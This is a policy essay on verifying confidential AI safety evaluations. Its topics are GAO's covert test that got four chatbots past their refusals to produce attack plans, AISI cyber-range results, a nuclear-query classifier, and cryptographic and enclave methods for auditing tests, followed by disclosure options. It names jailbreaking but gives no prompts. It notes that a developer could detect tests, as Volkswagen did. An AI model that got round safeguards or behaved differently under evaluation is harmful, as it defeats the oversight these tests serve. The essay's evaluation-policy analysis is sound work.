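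In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

The office chose the four platforms using survey and web-traffic data (MeriTalk, 2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It ran one test on each platform, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

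All four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got round the safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, and each platform gave them usable information in less than 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews. A bomb squad commander confirmed that a device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

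One of the chatbots' attack plans included a map with roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets, according to the Associated Press story in WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office judged the plans largely viable, but it had altered some checks for safety and had not tested every instruction, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

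The published report names the four platforms but labels them A to D in the detailed findings, so readers can't tell which one produced which plan. It also leaves out the prompts, the methods for bypassing safeguards and the attack instructions. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, told Cybernews that the office had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work.

Anthropic objected that there were too few trials for statistical significance, that the tests captured a single moment, and that they didn't support comparisons between platforms. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with all three points. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 2.5 per cent. Even if the four tests are treated as repeats of one test, the true rate could be as low as 40 per cent.

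The omission has limited effect on GAO's main finding, that a determined user *could* get such information from each platform. One verified success per platform is enough to show this, but not how often an attempt would work or which platform is safest. Each platform had only one test, and the scenarios differed, so naming the platforms in the results would have invited a comparison that the evidence couldn't support.

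The missing baseline is a bigger problem. Anthropic pointed out that GAO hadn't measured what someone could achieve without AI, so it couldn't say how much the platforms had helped. According to IBTimes UK, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO states in its website summary that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", though the information wasn't new. The "hours" figure comes from the tests, but "weeks or months" is an estimate because there was no control group.

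OpenAI made a related complaint that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their outside research. Readers would normally check the transcripts to see who contributed what. Without releasing them, GAO could have published a table showing whether each element of a plan came from the platform, the investigators or another source, while leaving out what the element was.

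Some of the most informative numbers come from the companies' replies. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and identified three that fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop and IBTimes UK. It then replayed the requests with the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and gave safer alternatives. No independent party checked that exercise, and even three bad answers may be enough for an attacker. If GAO had published its own count of prompts, refusals and harmful answers for each platform, readers could have roughly judged how much persistence the attacks took, without attackers learning a technique.

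Anthropic told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings and asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards, Scripps News reports in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. A developer in that position could get the successful prompts privately under ISED's three-audience scheme. GAO withheld the prompts from the public because others might repeat the experiment, but that reason hardly applies to the company that can fix the fault.

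### UK AISI's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute can report much more than a pass or fail on a test of a dangerous capability while revealing very little about the method. It breaks a hard task into smaller ones with milestones, or gives partial marks for unfinished work. It adopted this approach to see how close a model was to a threshold, because with only a pass or fail it would have no warning until the model passed.

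UK AISI's published results from its cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks built for practising attacks, show how a report can be useful when details are left out. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture completely. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

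A reader can learn a lot from these few numbers. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the 30 per cent figure is only a rough estimate. The average of 22 steps shows that the failed attempts usually completed many of the steps, which is useful to a company planning its defences. An attacker can't learn from the figures how to carry out any of the steps.

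UK AISI also published how much computing the models used, measured in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In an earlier study on its ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Readers who know the budget can therefore tell when a model might have scored higher with more tokens.

Step counts also have weaknesses. The steps aren't equally hard, so a model that goes from 16 to 22 may have completed one hard step and then five easy ones. The range also had no active defenders, as UK AISI acknowledged, so the results show what a model can do to a poorly guarded network. The comparison with people relies on an estimate of how long an expert would need, rather than on results from experts who attempted the whole range under the same conditions.

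The institute could publish other information at little risk. Before it gets the model, it plans each test, including the scoring rules and the kinds of headline claim it expects to make, and outside advisers give feedback on these plans. It has also described three tiers of testing, from automated checks that take a few days to expert work that takes several weeks. A report that named the tier and included the original plan, with any dangerous parts blacked out, would let readers see how hard the testers had tried and whether they had changed the rules afterwards.

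### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a *classifier* to filter dangerous conversations. It separates questions about building a nuclear weapon from harmless ones about topics such as power stations or medical isotopes. Anthropic described the project in August 2025.

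American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, so the NNSA couldn't give a company a list of dangerous questions and correct answers. Anthropic also wouldn't share its customers' conversations with the government. Instead, the NNSA prepared a list of risk indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial prompts.

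The public got the outline of this process and some accuracy figures, but not the indicators. On more than 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96 per cent.

The first of these figures is the most useful because it shows that the classifier missed about one dangerous prompt in 20. Overall accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. With the same error rates, the classifier would be 97.4 per cent accurate if half the prompts were dangerous and 99.9 per cent accurate if only one in 50 were.

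A report of "no false alarms" should also say how many harmless prompts were tested. If there were 100, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 3 per cent, or 30,000 in every million harmless conversations about nuclear topics. In real use, the classifier did raise some false alarms when news from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported this itself and explained that a further check, which looked at several conversations together, had identified the flagged conversations as harmless.

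An outsider can't judge whether the artificial prompts resemble what a real weapon-builder would ask. Only someone who knows the indicators could judge that, and the NNSA, the obvious candidate, had helped create the classifier. A second group of cleared specialists, for instance at a national laboratory that took no part in the project, could write its own prompts and publish only the two error rates and the number of prompts used to measure each.

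### How the three reports score

| What the reader needs | GAO's covert test | UK AISI's corporate range | Anthropic and the NNSA's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelled | Met: two scenarios, in general terms | Met: takeover of a company network without active defenders | Partly: weapon-related questions, with the indicators secret |
| Number and type of tasks | Met: one test on each of four platforms | Met: 32 steps, 10 attempts | Partly: over 300 prompts, but not how many were harmless |
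| Validation | Partly: experts and site visits, but not every step tested | Partly: clear milestones on a private range | Partly: NNSA expertise, but no separate check |
| Human baseline | Missing | Partly: estimated time for an expert | Missing |
| Elicitation effort | Partly: under 12 hours and common techniques | Met: attempts and token budget | Missing: no measure of efforts to evade the filter |
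| Uncertainty | Partly: admits the sample is too small | Partly: readers can calculate it from the attempts | Partly: error rates without ranges |
| What the tester removed and why | Met: categories and a safety reason | Partly: general policy, no list | Partly: general explanation, no list |

None of the three has a measured human baseline, although publishing one would endanger nobody. The obstacle is the resources needed to measure one. The AI Security Institute notes that human studies take too long to cover every field. GAO could have run a much smaller test than the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, such as giving a second team of investigators the same scenarios, the same 12 hours and a search engine, but no chatbot. A handful of people wouldn't have produced a precise figure, but they might have shown whether "weeks or months" was roughly right.

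## Can an outsider check a test without seeing it?

Even when a public report lists everything it omits, readers have to trust that the test existed as described and that the tester ran it that way. Four techniques can replace some of that trust with evidence: a digital fingerprint of the test, a random sample read by a trusted reviewer, protected hardware, and a mathematical proof. Testers and developers each have something to hide from the other, and protected hardware addresses this problem too.

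### Why both sides want privacy

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need the model's internals, details of its training or a version without safeguards. The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting what it learns. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator work, but that exposes the test questions.

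Evaluators usually send their questions to a system that the developer runs. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't check. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with car emissions tests. The US procedure was public, and Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from details such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. The cars kept their emissions controls fully on only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it controls the model and usually knows when a test is taking place.

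One of the two main objections to keeping tests private from developers is that developers can help evaluators. After reading an audit of one of its models by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give evaluators more access and information without seeing the questions, though evaluators may then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

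The other objection is that nobody can criticise a hidden test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and being more open about less sensitive tests. But accreditation can only show that an evaluator is generally reliable, not that a particular answer key is correct, and FrontierMath showed that a respected organisation can miss many errors. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control.

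### A fingerprint published in advance

A *cryptographic commitment* lets a tester lock in the contents of a test without revealing them. The tester puts the questions, answer key, scoring rule and threshold into one file and adds a long random number. It runs the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters called a *hash*. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The tester publishes the hash before the test. Later it can show the file to a judge or regulator, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

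The random number keeps people from guessing the threshold. If the tester hashed only the threshold, anyone who knew it was a whole number from 0 to 100 could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since the tester published the hash. In the laboratory trial, Hong's team lowered a pass mark after the study had ended and explained why. A published hash would expose a team that made such a change without disclosing it. A matching hash doesn't prove that the tester used the file or that the questions are good. A tester could also publish hashes of ten versions and later reveal only the most convenient one, so a regulator should accept only one hash for each test.

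*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes running such a scheme on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite. In its pilot study, AI models acting as judges changed some of their scores once they were no longer blind. The ledger mainly adds a reliable date, which a court registry or a newspaper notice could also provide.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers make commitments too, by fixing a hash (a digital fingerprint) of an AI system during development and deployment so that they can't change the system unnoticed. An outsider could then check that a company tested the same model it sells. But customers who use a model over the internet can't compute its hash themselves, so they would need another party or protected hardware to do it for them.

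### A random sample

A trusted reviewer can read part of a secret test and publish the number of faults without publishing the questions. The tester must not choose which part the reviewer reads. If the tester has published a separate hash for every item beforehand, it can't replace an embarrassing item undetected after the sample is drawn.

Suppose 5 per cent of the items in a large test are faulty. Each item drawn has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, so if a reviewer reads a random sample of 60, the chance of finding no faulty ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. If 10 per cent are faulty, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. If only 1 per cent are faulty, it rises to about 55 per cent, and the reviewer would have to read about 300 items for a 95 per cent chance of finding a faulty one.

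A reviewer is slightly more likely to find a fault in a small test, because they never draw the same item twice. If 15 of 300 items are faulty, a sample of 60 misses them all about 3.2 per cent of the time. The EU's code of practice requires at least five random samples from each evaluation. If one answer in 20 had a scoring error, five samples would miss the problem 77 per cent of the time.

These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding none in a sample of 60 items, when 5 per cent of items are faulty, rises from 4.6 to 22 per cent. Human reviewers missed most of FrontierMath's errors, and a larger sample wouldn't have helped much if they couldn't recognise them.

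A reviewer can sample a test's records as well as its questions. In the imaginary cyber test, testers left a password in the network in 12 of 100 runs. A reviewer who read 20 logs at random would have a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one of the 12. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs as one way to detect selective disclosure by a company, though the sample can't include logs that somebody deleted beforehand.

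If an honest and competent reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 60 items, that supports the claim that fewer than about 5 per cent of all the items are faulty. It can't rule out one disastrous item in a thousand.

### Protected hardware

A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. A developer can load its model there, a tester can load its questions, and neither has to show them to the other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

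1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and issues a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's digital signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the result. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
4. The developer and the tester each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. If everything matches, they send in the encrypted model and questions.
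5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

An attestation proves that particular software ran on a genuine chip. Both sides still have to trust that the software doesn't leak, that the chip has no exploitable flaw, and that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company aren't working together against them. Such chips have had exploitable flaws before. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several successful attacks on enclaves, including one that gives the processor false information about where its data sits in memory.

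The first practical test of an enclave on an advanced AI chip between two organisations took place in 2024, when staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They ran GPT-2, an openly available model, on just five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the exercise lasted 28 minutes, but moving the data and running the model took only 71 seconds. Participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run and approving it, even though they were all on the same call.

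Schnabl and colleagues built a more complete system that also lets users check that a reply came from the model that passed the audit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their Amazon enclave didn't support graphics chips, so they compressed the model to fit and ran it on ordinary processors.

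| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, graphics chip, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the two set-ups without an enclave. 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics chip. Most of the gap comes from the slow processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable graphics chip to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

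They also point out that an audit could run on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because a thief has to break only one of the enclaves.

In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research ways of testing models while keeping the data, the model or the questions confidential. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), gives national security as one reason for confidentiality. It contains no research results.

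In August, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests of a company's private model. AVERI, an auditing research institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts on the same model, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

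*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model. The technical report by Trask and colleagues is more cautious. Both sides were supposed to be able to black out private parts of their code, while software checked that the hidden parts used only approved functions that can't send data out. Google's model relied on too many of the company's own functions for this to work throughout, so nobody outside Google could check all the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

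Google also owned the cloud in which the test ran, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI relied on hardware from Intel and NVIDIA to keep Google out of a computer that Google owned. That is still better than a promise, because to log the prompts Google would have had to, for example, defeat the hardware, hide something in the unchecked code, or vouch for a false attestation. An independent cloud company and an independent verification service would make the test stronger.

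AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them, so more than a score left the enclave. This suits a test of harmful content, which often needs human judgement, but the evaluator ends up holding any dangerous answers. Trask and colleagues don't report the scores or what the pilot cost to run. Their figure for the enclave's computing overhead, less than 5 per cent, comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip.

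The next obstacle is model size, since the pilot used a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold it, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tried a cluster. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model. A test that gives a model tools and a network to attack would also be harder to isolate than a list of questions. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) treats enclaves as one layer of protection, alongside on-site work under strict rules and confidentiality agreements.

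### Mathematical proof

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the model with a certain fingerprint scored 60 per cent on the test with a certain fingerprint. Brundage and colleagues note that a company could publish such a proof, which anyone could check without having to trust an auditor or the kind of chip an enclave relies on.

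The developer first publishes a commitment to the model. It then runs the test and records the calculation, which for a language model is a huge number of additions and multiplications. In many proof systems, software turns this record into a polynomial, an algebraic expression that has the required form only if every step is correct. The checker evaluates the polynomial at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so with *p* possible points a false record passes with probability at most *d*/*p*. For a degree of one million and 2⁶¹ possible points, that probability is less than one in a trillion. Extra random numbers keep the checked values from revealing anything about the model.

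Such proofs are weak at keeping a test secret from the developer, which normally has to run the model and therefore sees the questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two designs from 2024, by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, assumed that the model's owner could see the whole audit. Such proofs suit a test that the developer is allowed to see or that the tester is about to retire.

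The other problem is that proofs take a long time to generate. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. At that rate, a test of 300 questions would take about three days. A year later, Schnabl and colleagues still considered the design by South's team orders of magnitude slower than an enclave.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) attempts a harder proof, of how a developer trained a model, and covers 14 model designs with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The only earlier training proof with public code that its team could rerun was for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. But the team measured individual operations on artificial data and added up the results for each design, so its figures are estimates rather than timings of complete training runs. A proof of training also doesn't establish how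 the model scored on a test.

*Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a prototype that proves a score was calculated correctly on a stated dataset without revealing the model's answers. The description gives no speed or cost. A complete proof would also have to show that the stated model produced those answers. For a model with a trillion parameters, more than 75 times the size of the largest design in *zkLLMPoT*, an enclave looks more practical for now.

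### A well-run test of the wrong thing

American regulators tested Volkswagen's cars, and the cars passed. Even a perfect proof that the test had run as claimed would not have revealed the cheating. The fraud came to light after researchers ran a different test, measuring emissions on the road.

In AI, the four techniques can show that a tester followed its procedure, but most of them can't show that the procedure measures the right danger.

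| What goes wrong | Commitment | Random sample | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester changes the pass mark after seeing the results | Shows it, once opened | No help | Shows it, if the attestation covers the scoring rule | Shows it, if the proof covers the scoring rule |
| The developer copies the questions during the test | No help | No help | Prevents it, if the software doesn't leak | No help |
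| The developer submits a weaker model than it sells | Shows it, if someone compares the fingerprints | No help | Same | Same |
| The answer key contains many errors | No help | Likely to find them | No help | No help |
| The questions cover the wrong danger | No help | A good reviewer may notice | No help | No help |
| The threshold is too high | No help | No help | No help | No help |

Only the sample helps catch errors in the answer key or test questions that measure the wrong danger, because the other techniques don't involve a person reading the test. FrontierMath's faulty answers would have passed every cryptographic check, and an enclave would have correctly attested the cyber test even with the password left in the network.

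Human reviewers therefore have to judge the test itself. A virologist can tell whether the questions cover the steps at which amateurs fail, and someone experienced in elicitation can tell whether the testers tried hard enough. An attestation might confirm a model's token budget, but it wouldn't show that the model would have done much better with a larger one, as models did on UK AISI's cyber ranges. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the ones a company has chosen.

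Someone also has to ask why the threshold is 25 per cent and not 15. The answer depends partly on evidence, such as how well people do without the model, and partly on how much risk the public should bear, which can't be calculated. In the nuclear case, a fingerprint of the regulator's final threat description would have matched, and investigators found the problem only by examining an earlier draft.

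## Who should see what? The main proposals compared

If only a human reader can tell whether a test measures the right danger, someone has to decide who may read it. Officials have five main options: (1) share everything only with the participating companies; (2) publish the threshold and the procedure but classify the tests; (3) show everything to a small body of cleared reviewers; (4) publish by default and justify each redaction to an arbiter; or (5) publish a test once they have retired it and the developers have fixed the faults it found. These proposals can be combined, and few people support any of them in its pure form.

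### Keeping it between officials and companies

The White House currently keeps its review framework secret. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, has made the best public case for a light review, though he was defending the June order and not the later decision to hide the framework. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that he wrote that a 30-day limit lets companies take part "without delaying new model releases". Secrecy arguably helps with speed. A company can ask the NSA whether an unfinished model is covered and get a quick answer, while rivals and campaigners could dispute published criteria. A company may also be slower to show officials a weakness if it expects them to publish it later.

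Some security specialists share the hope of a head start in cyberspace, including Jen Roberts in the collection by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes, without fully sharing, the hawks' view that states have always taken control of technologies that could challenge their monopoly on force, and that frontier AI is becoming one. A hawk could also object to making the threshold public, because a foreign government that knows it and sees a model released a month late can guess that the model exceeded it.

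The hardest objection is that outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that an administration could use security as "a pretense to block or handicap a model", according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says the public can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good. That worry is serious because the secret test may be no better than the available security evaluations, which Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, called "not fantastic" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

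Sacks also described the threshold publicly, writing that the framework is meant for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version. Nobody seems to think this description helped attackers, but developers can't tell from it whether their own models qualify.

### Publishing the threshold but not the test

Export controls have worked this way for decades, as De Mooy argues. The US Commerce Department publishes a list of goods that may need a licence, with a technical limit for many of them. For ordinary encryption, the list covers products whose secret key is longer than 56 bits. A software company can check its own code against this limit, while the government keeps secret which ciphers it can break.

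One objection to publishing a limit is that companies will build to just below it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met that threshold, so the company made a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. But because the limit was public, everyone could see what Nvidia had done, and a year later the department rewrote the rule. A company that learned of a secret limit could do the same, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

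A harder problem is that no single number measures an AI model's hacking ability the way key length measures the strength of encryption. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, makes the best case that a cyber threshold is still workable. It argues that a model either exploits a software vulnerability or doesn't, which is much easier to settle than whether it could help build a bioweapon. That is true of a single vulnerability, but people designing a benchmark also have to decide how hard the targets are and how much help the model gets. The Brennan Center, a law institute, also expects government testers and developers to disagree about how serious their findings are.

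De Mooy wants a developer to be able to predict, before it finishes training, whether its model will face review. A threshold of 25 per cent on secret scenarios wouldn't allow that, because the developer couldn't measure its own score. She proposes a public screen followed by classified tests. For example, the government could publish a practice set and require any model that solves 15 per cent of it to take the secret test, where the threshold is 25 per cent. The lower figure allows for models that do worse on the practice set than on the secret test.

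She would judge any scheme by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

- What makes a model subject to review?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

A government could answer all five without publishing a single test item.

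### Showing everything to cleared reviewers

Mingyan Liu proposed a version of this in a memo published on 9 October 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The US defence department sponsors several research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that have cleared staff and secure buildings and are allowed to take little outside work. Under Liu's plan, a developer would give its model to one of these centres, which would run the classified tests, keep the full logs, and report that the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined". The NSA Director would still make the decision. Liu borrows this division of labour from FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, in which outside assessors test a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk.

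The plan's main attraction is that a qualified expert with no stake in the outcome would see the whole test. Liu also thinks the plan would persuade more companies to volunteer. Companies can't now examine the benchmark or check that officials apply it consistently, so they may decide taking part isn't worth the effort.

The proposal would be expensive. The full memo, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million for each later year, with 15 to 30 evaluations a year initially. Liu calls these figures rough starting points. The later budgets work out to between $0.7 million and $3.3 million per evaluation. Even the lowest first-year figure is three times CAISSI's whole budget. Liu rejects CAISSI for the job because it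 has too few staff to test models within 30 days.

The plan also has a gap, because the centres would have no duty to ask whether the threshold was right. Liu's summary calls them assessors of "evaluation standards", but in her detailed steps they test models against benchmarks that the agencies have already written. A centre could mention a bad scenario in its report's section on limitations.

### Publishing by default

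The 28 organisations that wrote to President Trump in September favour publication by default. Their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), says there is an "unequivocal duty to disclose" the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an essay in Homeland Security News Wire, gives the best reason for publication. People want a government evaluation as a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and it can't reassure them if they can't read it.

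This proposal depends on the arbiter. The United States already has one for classified documents in general, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, made up of senior officials from several departments. People can appeal to the panel if an agency refuses their request to declassify a document. The panel has released at least some additional text from most of the documents it has ruled on, though appeals can take years.

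The hardest objection is that an arbiter can make an irreversible mistake. Intelligence officials also worry about the "mosaic" effect, in which an adversary combines several harmless facts into a damaging one. An arbiter who sees one redaction at a time may miss this, and the people best placed to spot it work for the agencies that want the secrecy.

### Publishing later

Delayed release comes from computer security, where researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until someone can fix it. Google's Project Zero team generally gives a software maker 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the fix, then publishes the details. Without a deadline, a company could ask for secrecy indefinitely.

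Exam boards have also used delayed disclosure. A 1979 New York law required university admissions test companies to release questions and answers after the tests were used. In 1981, after the makers of the Preliminary SAT had begun releasing past papers, a Florida teenager showed that the official answer to a geometry problem was wrong, an error that published average scores could not have revealed. The makers raised about 240,000 scores.

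The strongest argument for delaying publication is that many secrets in an AI test lose their value quickly, as testers replace the items and developers patch the faults. The main objection is that testers could use a bad benchmark on several generations of models before anyone outside saw it. Officials could also keep a test in use just to avoid publishing it. Some scenarios may never be safe to release, such as an attack on power-station equipment that operators can't replace for 20 years.

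An expiry date set in advance would deal with the stalling. American classification rules already require one, but the default is ten years when officials can't name an earlier date. That is too long for frontier models, which are out of date in months.

### One benchmark under all five

Suppose the classified benchmark consists of 80 mock computer networks, and a model that breaks into at least 20 of them (25 per cent) must go through review before release. Suppose also that the agencies have made two mistakes. In 16 of the networks, the way in is a flaw that public websites have described for years, so a model may be reproducing it from its training data. The agencies also raised the threshold from 20 to 25 per cent after a large company complained.

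A small developer's model breaks into 22 of 80 networks, including 12 of the 16 with well-known flaws. It breaks into only 10 of the other 64, or about 16 per cent, but still faces review. The large company's model breaks into 18 of the 80, or 22.5 per cent, and is not reviewed, although it would have been under the old threshold.

The table shows who would see each layer under each proposal. No advocate has addressed every row, so some cells are inferred from the proposal's reasoning.

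| Detail | Closed scheme | Public threshold | Cleared reviewers | Default publication | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure and appeals | Agencies and participating firms | Public | Agencies, firms and reviewers | Public | Public at once |
| Threat | Agencies and participating firms | Public in general terms | Agencies and reviewers | Public, without sensitive routes to harm | Public at once in general terms |
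| Threshold | Agencies and participating firms | Public | Agencies and reviewers | Public unless the agency shows harm | Public when the agencies replace it |
| Type of task | Agencies and participating firms | Public in outline | Agencies and reviewers | Public | Public at once in outline |
| Test items and key | Agencies | Agencies | Agencies and reviewers | Agencies; the arbiter on appeal | Public on retirement, except lasting hazards |
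| Elicitation | Agencies | Agencies | Agencies and reviewers | Effort public; attack methods closed | Public after repairs |
| Scoring rule | Agencies | Public | Agencies and reviewers | Public | Public on retirement |
| Results | Agencies and the tested developer | Tested developer; public gets the outcome | Agencies, reviewers and the tested developer | Public | Public some time after the model's release |
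| Weaknesses found | Agencies and the tested developer | Agencies and the tested developer | Agencies, reviewers and the tested developer | Tested developer in full; public in outline | Public after repairs |

In the closed scheme, both mistakes probably go uncorrected. The participating firms know the threshold, but the firm that benefited won't complain, and only the agencies see the networks.

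Publishing the threshold would reveal the change from 20 to 25 per cent and force officials to explain it, but it would not reveal the recycled flaws in the 16 networks. Under Liu's plan, cleared reviewers would almost certainly notice those flaws while running the tests. However, they would receive the threshold as already settled, and would catch the mistake of raising it only if somebody gave them the earlier drafts, which the congressional investigators of the nuclear standard had.

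Default publication could reveal both problems. The agencies would have to publish the threshold and describe where the scenarios came from. Any competent researcher who read "16 of 80 use flaws with published fixes" would notice the problem without learning which flaws were used. This works only if the agencies know about the problem and describe it honestly. Delayed release would let outsiders find the 16 networks, but perhaps two years after the small developer lost its month.

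### Who has to prove what?

Defenders of secrecy argue that officials should withhold a document when in doubt, because they can later release one they wrongly withheld but can't take back one they wrongly released. For the same reason, they say, the person who wants the document should show why the risk is worth taking.

Advocates of disclosure reply that harmful secrets usually go uncorrected because they stay hidden, whereas people notice a harmful release. Someone requesting disclosure also can't explain why a particular paragraph matters without having read it. De Mooy would therefore put the burden of explanation on the government. If it restricts a model, it should give the developer a written account of the evidence, with only narrow redactions, and the right to appeal to a different authority. It should also publish annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, for how long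 and with what outcome. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it.

The asymmetry argument is persuasive for withholding a working attack but weak for withholding an appeals procedure. The burden of justifying secrecy could reasonably vary with the layer of information. An expert's sworn explanation might be enough to withhold a test item, while an agency that wants to hide a deadline or a definition should have to describe the specific harm that disclosure would cause.

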